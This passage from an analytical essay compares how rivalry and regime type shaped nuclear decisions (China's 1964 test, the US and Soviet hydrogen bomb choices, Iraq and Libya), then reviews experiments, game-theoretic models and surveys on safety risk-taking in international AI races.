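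India had no such protector. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri at first refused to change course, and Time's *Bomb on a Bullock Cart* quotes him telling students, "We cannot change our conviction because of China's action." According to *Shastri gets his way on nuclear policy*, a column reposted by India Environment Portal, he tried to satisfy less patient members of parliament from his own party by authorising a project to study an underground nuclear explosion, which he presented as a way to dig tunnels and canals. A peaceful explosion uses much the same technology as a bomb. As in Washington in 1957, legislators pushed a cautious elected leader further than he had wanted to go.

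Scholars disagree about how much of India's nuclear effort the Chinese test caused. Chakma, in *India's Nuclearisation Process*, traces the effort's origin to the security dilemma the test created. *The Trajectory of India's Nuclear Weapons Development Program* (2025) disputes this, arguing that India was producing weapons-grade plutonium by May 1964, five months before the test. But the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, reports that the reprocessing plant began receiving spent fuel only in mid-1964 and worked so badly that India lacked enough plutonium for one device until about 1969.

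The two sides are partly discussing different things. India was already building its plutonium plant when China tested its bomb, so the test did not give India the ability to make plutonium. Shastri approved an explosives project after the test, and that decision is more plausibly an effect of it. Even then, the military danger may not have been the main reason. The Wilson Center's *Hawks and Doves* describes a defence ministry note from August 1965 in which Indian commanders called the Chinese bomb a long-term threat and worried more about conventional attack.

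#### Taiwan

Taiwan seems at first to support the regime account. It was the only dictatorship of the four, and the only place in East Asia where American officials reported panic. Leading figures in Chiang's government wanted to attack the mainland before China could build up its nuclear forces, a far greater gamble than anything Japan or Australia considered.

However, Taiwan was by far the most exposed of the four. Chiang still claimed to be the rightful ruler of China, and Beijing intended to take the island. An elected government in Taipei might have been just as frightened. In 1963, American analysts had predicted that a test would shock Taiwan's leaders even if they saw it coming, but expected only "apprehension, disapproval and disquiet" in Japan.

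Democratic governments have also considered preventive attacks. Burr's documents show that the Kennedy administration considered one in 1963, when China had no bomb and little means of striking the United States. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, suggested that an "accidental drop" on China's nuclear facilities might be possible with Soviet cooperation. In April 1964 a State Department study argued against a strike, partly because bombers might miss some of the facilities, and by the time China tested a bomb, the government had decided not to attack.

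A democracy and a dictatorship both considered the same risky attack, and neither carried it out. Risk-taking is what a government chooses when it can act. Chiang needed American help and did not get it, so his case shows only what his government wanted. Researchers who count his proposal as risk-taking should also count the American plans. If they count only attacks, both governments score zero.

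#### Australia and the limits of four cases

Australia is the closest of the four to a comparison group, because China's first bomb could not easily reach it. But its government was worried about Indonesia at the time, and a researcher who checked only the dates would mistake its announcement of conscription in November 1964 for a reaction to China. Australia's interest in a bomb was clearest under Prime Minister John Gorton, who took office in 1968, four years after the Chinese test and too late to attribute that interest to a single explosion.

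Four states are also too few for a statistical test. If regime type made no difference, Taiwan, the one dictatorship, would still have a 1 in 4 chance of reacting most strongly. With three dictatorships and three democracies, the probability that the dictatorships would have the three strongest reactions by chance falls to 1 in 20, or 0.05, because there are 20 ways to choose three states from six. A useful study would need at least three states of each type, with similar exposure and similar allies. Adding dictatorships on good terms with China would not help, because a Chinese bomb would not have frightened them in the same way.

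Soviet leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev from power on 14 October, two days before the test, which complicates the comparison. He had quarrelled bitterly with China, and nobody yet knew whether his successors would repair the alliance. A neighbour that became more anxious that week may have feared the bomb, a renewed partnership between China and the Soviet Union, or both. The change mattered especially for India, because American officials were discussing whether to offer it security assurances jointly with Moscow. Researchers can avoid this problem by using only reactions between Rusk's warning and 14 October, but those were reactions to a forecast of the test.

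### Using Soviet technology to measure American pressure

In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2023) use the same rivalry, without relying on a single date, to study whether NASA's spending made American manufacturing grow. They could not simply compare places that received NASA money with places that didn't, because NASA hired the most capable firms, which might have grown anyway.

Kantor and Whalley used Soviet space technology to identify American industries that were likely to receive NASA contracts once the space race began, for reasons that had little to do with their later prospects. American firms had no influence on which technologies the Soviet programme used, since the two countries barely traded or shared knowledge. Kantor and Whalley took descriptions of those technologies from declassified CIA estimates and compared their wording with American patents from before 1958. They counted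 an industry in a particular county as having high space capability if it had already patented similar technology.

They then made what statisticians call a triple-difference comparison, which adds a further comparison to difference-in-differences. Suppose that after 1958 output in the space industries grows by 40% where early patents matched Soviet technology and by 25% where they did not. In other industries the figures are 15% and 10%. The estimated effect is

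(40 − 25) − (15 − 10) = 10 percentage points.

Subtracting the 5-point gap in the other industries removes any general advantage of places with such patents. Kantor and Whalley applied this method to 86 urban counties and 19 industries from 1947 to 1992.

The study found that NASA contracts increased manufacturing output, employment and investment, but found no sign that they made nearby firms more productive. Each extra dollar of contracts was associated with about $1.60 of extra manufacturing output, roughly the same as for other government spending. Matching and non-matching industries had followed similar trends before the race began, which makes the comparison more credible. One weakness is that the descriptions of Soviet technology came from American analysts, who may have more readily noticed what American firms already understood.

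These results are about growth, so they don't show whether the space race made anyone less careful. The same method could show this if researchers measured skipped safety tests instead of output. They would use a rival's technical choices to predict which weapons programmes would face the most pressure to hurry, then check whether those programmes skipped more tests after the breakthrough than programmes in fields where the rival had made no progress.

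Such a study would miss any pressure that affected all programmes equally. To estimate a regime effect, researchers would have to repeat it in a country with a different form of government and a similar rival, and they would need access to both countries' test records.

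## Reading the record of a decision

Records can also help explain why a government took a risk, which a count of skipped tests cannot do. Minutes, memoranda and letters contain evidence of what leaders feared, whom they consulted and which options they ignored. Process tracing means testing rival explanations of one decision against this detailed evidence.

The researcher starts by stating both explanations of the decision. In the systemic account, the government went ahead because of its rival, and a differently ruled government in its place would have done the same. In the regime account, the government went ahead because of its form of rule, and a differently ruled government facing the same rival would have chosen otherwise. The researcher then writes down what each account predicts before opening the files, because almost any document can seem to fit a favourite explanation afterwards.

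| | If the systemic account is right | If the regime account is right |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Work speeds up after news about the rival | Work speeds up after a change at home, such as a purge or a fight over budgets |
| Arguments | Private papers turn on what the rival can do | Private papers turn on votes, money or the leader's position |
| People consulted | Objectors get a hearing and lose the argument about the rival | Objectors are absent, or people the leader needs push him one way |
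| Options dropped | The leader rejects options that would leave the rival ahead | Nobody with access to the leader has a reason to propose the alternative |

### Hoop tests, smoking guns and odds

A hoop test checks a prediction that must hold for an explanation to remain plausible, though passing does little to confirm the explanation. For example, if fear of a Soviet bomb caused an American decision, the president must have known about the bomb before he decided. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports the explanation, but failing does little to weaken it. Finding a private note in which the president wrote that he would refuse the weapon if the Soviets could not build it would pass this test. Most presidents don't write such notes, so not finding one would prove little.

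An article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) points out that these tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the systemic account is right / chance if the regime account is right).

Suppose a researcher thinks the systemic and regime accounts are equally likely, then finds a document that had a probability of 0.8 under the systemic account and 0.2 under the regime account. The odds move from even to 4 to 1 in favor of the systemic account. A speech about national security might have a probability of 0.95 under one account and 0.90 under the other, because leaders give such speeches whatever their motives. That speech would move even odds only to 1.06 to 1.

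The same rule explains why the two tests work in opposite directions. In a hoop test, the evidence might have a probability of 0.98 if the explanation is true and 0.60 if it is false. Finding the evidence then raises the odds of the explanation by a factor of only 1.6, while establishing that it doesn't exist cuts them by a factor of 20 (0.40 / 0.02). In the other test, the probabilities might be 0.20 and 0.01. Finding the evidence then multiplies the odds by 20, while failing to find it lowers them by only about a fifth.

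Researchers can multiply the ratios for several documents only if the documents are independent. Two independent documents, each with a ratio of 4, give odds of 16 to 1. If the second writer copied the first, the odds are still 4 to 1.

### The American decision

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and President Truman announced it on 23 September. Over the next four months his advisers argued in secret about whether to develop the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic explosion to set off a far larger one.

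The choice counts as risk-taking because the people making it knew of serious dangers. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to Truman, the five commissioners warned that radioactivity from perhaps ten such bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere. They also agreed that the arms race would intensify if both countries went ahead.

The timing supports the systemic account. Physicists met at Los Alamos in April 1946 to review wartime work on the Super (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990). Truman was already president, under the same constitution, but the United States did not make the weapon a high priority for more than three years. On 5 October 1949, less than two weeks after the Soviet test was announced, Commissioner Lewis Strauss urged his colleagues to make an intensive effort. However, people who already wanted the bomb could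 have used the Soviet test as an argument for it, so the timing would not be very surprising under a domestic explanation.

The commission's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), opposed Strauss. The committee met on 29 and 30 October under J. Robert Oppenheimer and unanimously rejected an all-out effort, although it gave the weapon a better than even chance of working within five years. Six members wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build it, even though the Soviets might succeed. They said that an American programme would not deter the Soviets, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge, and thought that the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke it.

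The commissioners then split three to two against developing the bomb "at this time". All five accepted that the Soviets could probably build one about as quickly as the Americans. They also agreed that hydrogen bombs might not greatly increase American power to retaliate by 1956, and that the United States might be the more vulnerable country, because a ship could carry a bomb too large for any aircraft. That three of five well-informed officials looked at the same rival and advised restraint weakens the claim that the situation left almost no choice, although advisers can be more relaxed about a threat than the president who will take the blame.

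#### What persuaded Truman

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the decision in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. The best-known evidence comes from Truman's seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950 with Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. Truman reportedly asked, "Can the Russians do it?" When they nodded, he said that in that case there was no choice.

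Truman's famous question is weaker evidence than it seems. The account of it comes from Acheson's assistant, who probably heard it from Acheson. An article published by Oxford University Press has Truman asking a different question, "What the hell are we waiting for?", and both remarks may be genuine. More importantly, Truman had already made up his mind. By 19 January he had told his staff that a paper from the Joint Chiefs of Staff "made good sense". The Chiefs had argued that a Soviet monopoly of the weapon would be "intolerable" and that American restraint would not prevent it. Their paper is better evidence than the question because Truman read it in private, before he decided.

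Truman's public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), which cited his duty to defend the country against any possible aggressor, is almost worthless for this purpose because he would have said much the same if he had been trying to please Congress.

There is some evidence that domestic politics pushed Truman toward the hydrogen bomb. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent him a 5,000-word case for the bomb and hinted at trouble in Congress if he refused. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes Truman complaining that the military establishment was "blitzing" him into it, but adds that he seems to have had little doubt about the outcome. The physicist Herbert York later calculated that the United States could have waited for a Soviet hydrogen bomb test and still caught up in time. Bundy found this persuasive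 technically but not politically, because a president who had waited would have suffered terrible damage at home when the Soviets succeeded. On that reading, the Soviet threat was more dangerous to Truman than to the country because he faced elections.

Secrecy also weakened the constraints on Truman. George Kennan, the State Department's senior adviser on the question, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. Truman wanted to decide before a public debate began, and he did. Calling the United States a democracy therefore overstates how far its institutions could restrain him on this issue. Yet McMahon and his allies were among the few legislators who knew about the hydrogen bomb, and they wanted it, so a larger role for Congress might have made it even harder for Truman to refuse.

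#### The option nobody developed

Fermi and Rabi's idea could have become a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, and each side could have checked the other's compliance without inspecting its territory. Truman received the main elements of such a ban but no worked-out proposal, so Bundy's statement that nobody presented the president with this choice is only partly true. The Atomic Energy Commission told him that two of its scientific advisers wanted to make American restraint conditional on a Soviet pledge, and that the United States would probably detect the first Soviet test. Even Strauss and Gordon Dean, the two commissioners who favoured development, suggested approaching Moscow secretly first.

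In Jervis's ranking, a state prefers mutual restraint to an arms race, so a government acting only out of fear of its rival had good reason to ask for more detail. The staff who prepared the final recommendation never studied the idea. Bundy partly blames domestic causes: secrecy, narrow departmental agendas and personal feuds. But he thinks secrecy and narrow agendas mattered less than the contrast between the Soviet Union, which the men in charge already feared and distrusted, and a weapon nobody yet knew how to make.

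A defender of the systemic account could therefore say that the idea failed mainly because officials expected Stalin to cheat. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued that a "government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds. If many officials reasoned this way, the pressure they felt came from their view of the Soviet regime as well as from Soviet power.

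Truman's January order was also more limited than the phrase "decision to build the hydrogen bomb" suggests. In a letter to Lilienthal, catalogued as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (1950), he directed the commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible, and left the scale and pace to the commission and the Defense Department. When he ordered an all-out effort in March, he knew that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had attended the 1946 conference, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. The confession came too late to affect the January order, but it may have influenced the March one.

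### The Soviet decision

Soviet interest in the hydrogen bomb began more than four years before Truman's order. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, the physicist Yakov Frenkel wrote to Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic project, in the autumn of 1945. A press report about a bomb a thousand times more powerful than existing ones alarmed the project's directors, according to an article in the November 1996 issue of Physics Today. In November 1945 Beria sent a physicist to Copenhagen to question Niels Bohr about it. In 1948 a group that included Andrei Sakharov began theoretical work on a design.

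Goncharov (1996) reports in *Thermonuclear Milestones* that within four days of Truman's directive, Beria's Special Committee discussed how to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb, and that on 26 February 1950 the Soviet government ordered work on two designs. In 1982 Bundy could say only that the Soviet decision came in the same months as the American one or earlier. Russian documents released since then have made the sequence much clearer.

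The four-day gap looks like a reaction to Truman, but it could be a coincidence. If the committee would have discussed the bomb about every 20 days anyway, the chance of a discussion falling in those four days is 0.2. If the chance was 0.8 when the committee was reacting to Truman, the evidence favours a reaction by 4 to 1. That ratio does not apply to the choice between pressure and regime type, because a Soviet government that answered to a parliament might also have met that week, and might then have decided to go more slowly.

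The Soviet acceleration has another plausible explanation. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) traces the high-priority effort to the success of the Soviet atomic test in August 1949, which would also have freed scientists for new work. Truman's order followed the same test, so the two programmes could have sped up together even if Soviet leaders had ignored the United States.

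#### Who could object, and what Stalin knew

Nobody in the Soviet system had the standing of the General Advisory Committee. Stalin's 1945 edict barred outsiders from interfering or even asking questions, and Bundy found no sign of hesitation in the Soviet accounts he had. The regime account predicts this silence, but so does the systemic account, since a frightened government would also have gone ahead quickly.

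Fuchs passed on information about American hydrogen bomb research in the late 1940s, so Soviet leaders knew the Americans were interested. But knowing about a threat did not always make them act. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), describing the historian David Holloway's research, reports that Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister, Molotov, were well informed about the American atomic bomb before Hiroshima but felt no urgency. A former KGB officer said Beria suspected a trick. A review of Holloway's book in The Independent quotes Beria warning an intelligence adviser, "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar."

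A regime that frightens its own intelligence officers may therefore react late to a real threat. Stalin's form of rule seems to have delayed a dangerous programme by weakening the pressure he felt, which is the opposite of what the regime account usually predicts. But democratic leaders can also doubt secret intelligence, so the delay isn't clearly an effect of personalist rule.

According to the bookseller Amok Dispatch, Holloway doubted that American restraint would have led Stalin to hold back, because of Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality". This may well be right, but no document can show how Stalin would have answered an offer that Truman never made. Holloway's judgement also concerns Stalin's character as much as his form of rule.

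### Scoring the evidence

The probabilities in this table are rough judgements, and other people could defend different ones. Writing them down lets a critic see which judgement to dispute. Ratios above 1 favour the systemic account.

| Evidence | Chance under systemic account | Chance under regime account | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | |
| Advocates press for the bomb within weeks of the Soviet test | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
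| The private paper that persuaded Truman turns on Soviet capability | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Truman's public statement cites defence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Most expert advisers accept the threat and still oppose the bomb | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Nobody develops the idea of a mutual ban | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| **Soviet Union** | | | |
| Beria makes inquiries after foreign reports of a superbomb | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
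| The Special Committee acts within four days of Truman's order | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| The record contains no objections | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the items are independent, the American evidence leaves the odds fairly close to even, at about 1.3 to 1, and the Soviet evidence favours the systemic account by about 2.4 to 1. Neither result is secure. Giving the timing of the American campaign a ratio of 3 would double the American odds to about 2.6 to 1. Someone who thought that any ruler like Stalin would watch his rival closely might raise both Soviet figures from 0.5 to 0.8, which would bring the Soviet odds to about even.

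The regime account also differs between the two countries. For the Soviet Union, it is that a constrained government would have been more careful, while for the United States it would have to be that democratic politics or secrecy pushed Truman towards the bomb, as legislators pushed Eisenhower to spend more after Sputnik. Multiplying the odds for the two countries together would therefore make no sense.

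Together, the two decisions are good evidence that democracy does not reliably prevent a government from taking this kind of risk. They also fit the override claim, because a democracy and a personalist dictatorship made the same choice within weeks of each other. But they can't confirm it, because both governments felt threatened and the claim requires a comparison with a low-threat case. The threats were also unequal, since the United States had far more atomic bombs. The two governments may also have differed greatly in how they treated programme workers or the people living near test sites.

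### How documents mislead

Leaders often cite a rival to justify what they want anyway. Researchers can best guard against this by checking when someone made the argument and to whom. A memorandum written before the decision, for a reader who did not need persuading, is better evidence than a speech written after it. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the 1950 review of American strategy, warned of much greater danger if the Soviets got a hydrogen bomb first, but it was written after Truman had decided. Exact wording also helps. In his October memorandum, Strauss called the Super the way to "stay ahead", which suggests that he wanted a lead as well as protection from a Soviet one. The same checks apply to talk of a race in AI policy.

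Comparing an open archive with a closed one can make regimes look different when they are not. The published American record includes the advisers' reports, and the State Department's guide to it, *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, also points to memoirs by Acheson, Kennan and Lilienthal. Suppose that if an adviser had objected, a researcher would have a 0.9 chance of finding a record of it in the United States and a 0.1 chance in the Soviet Union. Finding no objection in the American files would then favour the view that nobody objected by 10 to 1 (1 / 0.1), while finding none in the Soviet files would favour it by only 1.1 to 1 (1 / 0.9).

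The imbalance is smaller than it used to be. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History in an interview that very extensive Russian sources are now available for the years up to the mid-1950s. But even a complete file can be misleading. Kurchatov was not allowed to tell his colleagues about Soviet espionage, so in seminars he suggested ideas from stolen documents as promising lines of research. A historian who had only the minutes of those seminars would credit Kurchatov with ideas that spies had obtained.

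The choice of cases can also mislead. The hydrogen bomb attracts attention because both governments built it. Suppose 18 of the 20 governments that took a certain risk feared a rival, and so did 72 of the 80 that held back. The rate is 90% in both groups, but a researcher who studied only the first group might conclude that fear explained the risk. Process tracing therefore needs cases of restraint, such as Japan after the Chinese test, or the United States before 1949, when it could have hurried the Super but did not.

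### Iraq and Libya from the inside

Records from personalist regimes can be very informative when researchers can access them. Braut-Hegghammer used documents and interviews with scientists, officers and former officials to reconstruct the history of the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes. She summarises her findings in *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016).

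A simple version of the regime account holds that a personalist ruler controls a dangerous programme because nobody can refuse him. The hoop test for this version is whether the ruler knew what the programme was doing, and it fails that test in Iraq. The programme's leaders reported selectively to Saddam Hussein and hid major failures and delays. He realised that he was not being told everything, but his government lacked the means to check. His son-in-law also broke Saddam's rule by seeking sensitive help from abroad. In Libya, some staff took second jobs or stayed at home because of the commute, leaving laboratories empty when the programme was supposed to be growing.

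If an Iraqi laboratory skipped a safety test, Saddam may have ordered the omission, or his scientists may have hidden it from him. Only the first is risk-taking by the leader, though the second could still be an effect of his regime, because he had weakened the institutions that might have caught it. Researchers who record only the skipped test cannot tell these cases apart. Because scientists may hide problems, reports to a ruler like Saddam are good evidence of what he believed when he made his choices, but not of what a programme had achieved.

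Braut-Hegghammer also found a pattern that a simple systemic account would not predict. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the United States struck Libya in 1986. Both attacks strengthened the rulers' commitment to nuclear weapons, but it later weakened as they dealt with wars against their neighbours and challenges at home. Only the challenges at home support a domestic explanation, because a neighbour's army is also a foreign threat, and a more immediate one than a distant enemy with better aircraft.

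Her sources have their own bias, since former weapons scientists have good reason to tell an interviewer that they resisted or deliberately worked slowly. The Iraqi and Libyan programmes also both failed and both rulers fell, which probably made it easier to find people willing to talk. North Korea's programme succeeded under a personalist regime that still controls its files, so the weak oversight in Iraq and Libya may be typical only of personalist programmes that fail.

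## What existing AI evidence can and cannot show

Governments rarely publish the private papers behind recent decisions on AI, so researchers can't yet study those decisions as historians have studied the hydrogen bomb. They have turned instead to experiments, mathematical models and public statements. Experiments have a great advantage over history because researchers can randomly assign who comes under pressure, but an experiment can only show the effects of the conditions it varies.

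### An experiment with racing companies

In Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people recruited online played in pairs, each running a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from then on had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with more steps won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

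Unsafe also paid more than Safe in every round, whatever the opponent did. But choosing it raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out the player's earnings from the race. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback. The risk was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and players' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 players from the second round onwards, in which players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk.

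The rules help explain why players still chose Unsafe at 90%. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays Safe. A player who chooses Unsafe once earns 10.4 units from the rounds, wins the prize of 100, and runs a 10% risk of losing it all, so the expected payoff is 0.9 × 110.4, or about 99 units. Playing Safe throughout would bring a tie and 59 units, while choosing Unsafe every time would bring about 12 on average. Occasional Unsafe play could therefore raise a player's expected payoff substantially even under the most dangerous rule, though this doesn't explain why Unsafe was as common at 90% as at 60%.

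Players in the 10% group, which Fernández Domingos and Han added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The lower risk could explain that rate, but so could other differences between the groups, including when they played. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant once the regressions controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

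#### Reacting to the opponent

After these results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. The coefficient was 0.64, so an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by e^0.64, or about 1.9. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

The figure of 1.9 applies to players who had just chosen Safe themselves, and it depends on the model. A simpler regression gives 2.4. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a type of regression that allows each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe play. It gives only 1.3, which narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). As in the "Dirty Pool" dispute, adjusting for each pair's tendency may remove a misleading association or absorb part of the real effect.

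The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simpler regression, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. In the fuller regression, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often if both players had just chosen Safe, but this result is significant only when the regression also includes the player's first move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated association is reversed.

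The payoff rules could also produce a link between falling behind and choosing Unsafe. Because losers could not suffer a setback, a player who expected to lose had nothing to fear from choosing Unsafe. A country that is losing an AI race could still cause a disaster, so it might have more reason to be cautious than a losing player.

The experiment can't show whether competition makes people take more risks, because every participant faced a rival under the same competitive rules. An opponent's Unsafe choice resembles a rise in pressure, but it was often a response to the player's own earlier choices. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as causal effects. A researcher could solve both problems by pairing some people with a computer that chose Unsafe at random and having others develop the technology without a rival.

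The experiment also provides no evidence about regime type, because no player was accountable to anyone. The results show at most how unconstrained decision makers respond to one another. Both the systemic and the regime accounts allow that such leaders may copy a reckless rival.

### What models of technology races assume

Models can include states and enmity where the experiment had only companies, but they show what would follow from a set of assumptions, not how governments behave. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology. Each state chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of avoiding a disaster if it wins. More safety means slower progress. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to both states. A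 rival's safe victory is worth 1 − η, where η stands for enmity. State i therefore tries to maximise

s_i P_i + (1 − η) s_j P_j,

where P_i and P_j are the two states' chances of winning.

The solution is simplest when both states know each other's capabilities and even a tiny lead in performance decides the race. The more capable state then wins, and its safety level is its capability lead divided by enmity (η), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.9, it chooses a safety level of 0.33, which leaves a 67% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.3, it chooses full safety. In this version of the model, systemic pressure comes from having a close rival and from how bad it would be to lose.

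*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) reaches a different conclusion about close races. In its model, states learn over time, and a state that knows more can use equally powerful technology more safely. If enmity is high and the state that is behind is fairly capable, it will gamble on technology it does not yet understand. Catching up then reduces the danger, whereas in the previous example a smaller lead makes a disaster more likely. The models therefore do not prove that close races are dangerous, because the result depends on which assumptions one chooses.

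The model also predicts that safety research can backfire. In one example with low enmity, the weaker state always deploys its technology when the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%, but may wait when the chance is higher. Reducing the chance from 18% to 16% could therefore lead the state to deploy when it would otherwise have waited. Neither state in the model has a legislature or a leader who can lose office, so regime type plays no part in these results.

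#### Where regime type appears

Emery-Xu and colleagues include regime type in an extension of their model. They let states differ in how much they value the outcome after a disaster, and assume that democracies tend to value it less, citing research that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. Suppose a safe win is worth 1 to both states, while a disaster is worth 0 to a democracy and 0.5 to an autocracy. If each is certain to win, cutting safety from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the democracy's expected value by 0.1 but the autocracy's by only 0.05. The autocracy will therefore trade safety for speed more readily.

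This is a regime effect, but the model assumes its cause, so it can't be evidence that real democracies are more careful with AI. The model also represents a form of government as a single number, which leaves out the veto players and leader selection that the regime account relies on.

The model also predicts, less obviously, that a democracy will choose less safety against an autocratic rival than against another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to skimp on safety. The rival's regime is then part of the pressure on the democracy. If an American programme and a Chinese one skipped similar numbers of tests, the model could explain the similarity even if the two governments valued safety differently. To test that explanation, a researcher would need to see how the United States behaved against an equally capable democratic rival.

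Other models leave out this comparison. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, the first author, is not the Bruce Bueno de Mesquita who devised the risk score.) AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed, and in a large enough market firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. This result concerns competition between companies, which can be intense within a single country and under any form of government.

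Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the United States and China as players in a game to explain why both are accelerating investment in AI despite acknowledging that it could fail catastrophically. In the game, each has reason to move before the other. This explanation resembles the override claim. But a model that can explain the two countries' similar behaviour without mentioning how they are ruled does not show that regime type made no difference.

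### Surveys and war games

Researchers can also ask people what they would do, or what they would want their government to do. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of nine countries, asked how appropriate various military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to suggesting attacks during combat. The average answer in the United States was 4.88 on a scale from 1 to 7. That figure measures support for military AI, not how support would change if people learned that a rival was ahead. To measure that change, researchers would have to randomly assign respondents different information about the rival and compare their answers.

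War games have several people respond to events together, which is closer to how governments decide than a questionnaire is. Fernández Domingos and Han cite a 2025 paper by Gruetzemacher and colleagues on simulation games of AI races. A game can reveal options and misunderstandings that a questionnaire would miss, but it estimates the effect of pressure only if the rival's position varies across otherwise identical games. These works are a small part of the research on AI competition, and other surveys or war games may already vary race pressure.

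### The missing experiment

To separate the two explanations, an experiment would vary both the rival's lead and the leader's domestic constraints. Some of those constraints could come from *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which asks what might make a national AI project less focused on racing and mentions bureaucracy, civilian advisers, public input and cautious leadership.

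Each participant could lead a fictional country that is about to deploy a powerful AI system. The country's engineers require ten safety tests, and the leader can propose to skip any of them. The researcher tells half the leaders that a rival is a year ahead and the other half that it is a year behind. In each group, half the leaders can decide alone, and the rest need the consent of a committee of fellow participants, which can also dismiss them and cancel their bonuses. A further group with no rival would show whether competition matters.

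The researcher should record both what the leader proposes and what the committee allows. If constrained leaders propose to skip as many tests as unconstrained ones but their committees refuse, the constraint works through veto players. If constrained leaders propose to skip fewer tests, fear of dismissal is the more likely reason.

Suppose that when the rival is behind, 30% of unconstrained leaders and 10% of constrained ones propose to skip at least one test. When the rival is ahead, the figures are 60% and 50%. The gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 10, as the override claim predicts. Detecting that change reliably would take about 3,100 participants, compared with about 800 to detect a 10-point average difference between constrained and unconstrained leaders. (Both figures assume an 80% chance of detecting the effect and proposal rates near 50%.)

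Few researchers could recruit thousands of officials. With 100 officials divided among the four groups, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be about 39 percentage points. A war game would have even less statistical power, because each team of eight makes one decision, so 100 officials would produce only about 12 decisions. It would be more practical to test the override claim on the public and run a smaller study of officials to see whether they respond in broadly the same way.

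Running the experiment in both the United States and China would help, but the difference between the two countries' averages would not isolate the effect of regime type, because Americans and Chinese people differ in many ways besides how they are governed, including how freely they can answer questions about their leaders. Asking about a fictional country would make the questions less sensitive. It would be more useful to test whether the same constraint reduces risk-taking by a similar amount in both countries.

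Even a perfect version of the experiment could test only the effects of veto players and accountability, and not the part of the regime account that concerns selection, because random assignment gives power to ordinary people, whereas a personalist ruler has often fought for it. A participant who may lose a small bonus also has much less at stake than a dictator who may lose his life.

### Is race language evidence of pressure?

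Officials and companies often say they must hurry because a rival will otherwise win. If they mean it, their statements are evidence that they feel systemic pressure. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that officials and AI firms "strategically wield national-security rhetoric" to avoid regulation. His examples include an OpenAI letter warning the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, though it did not become law. Supporters of the ban said that America would otherwise lose the race to China.

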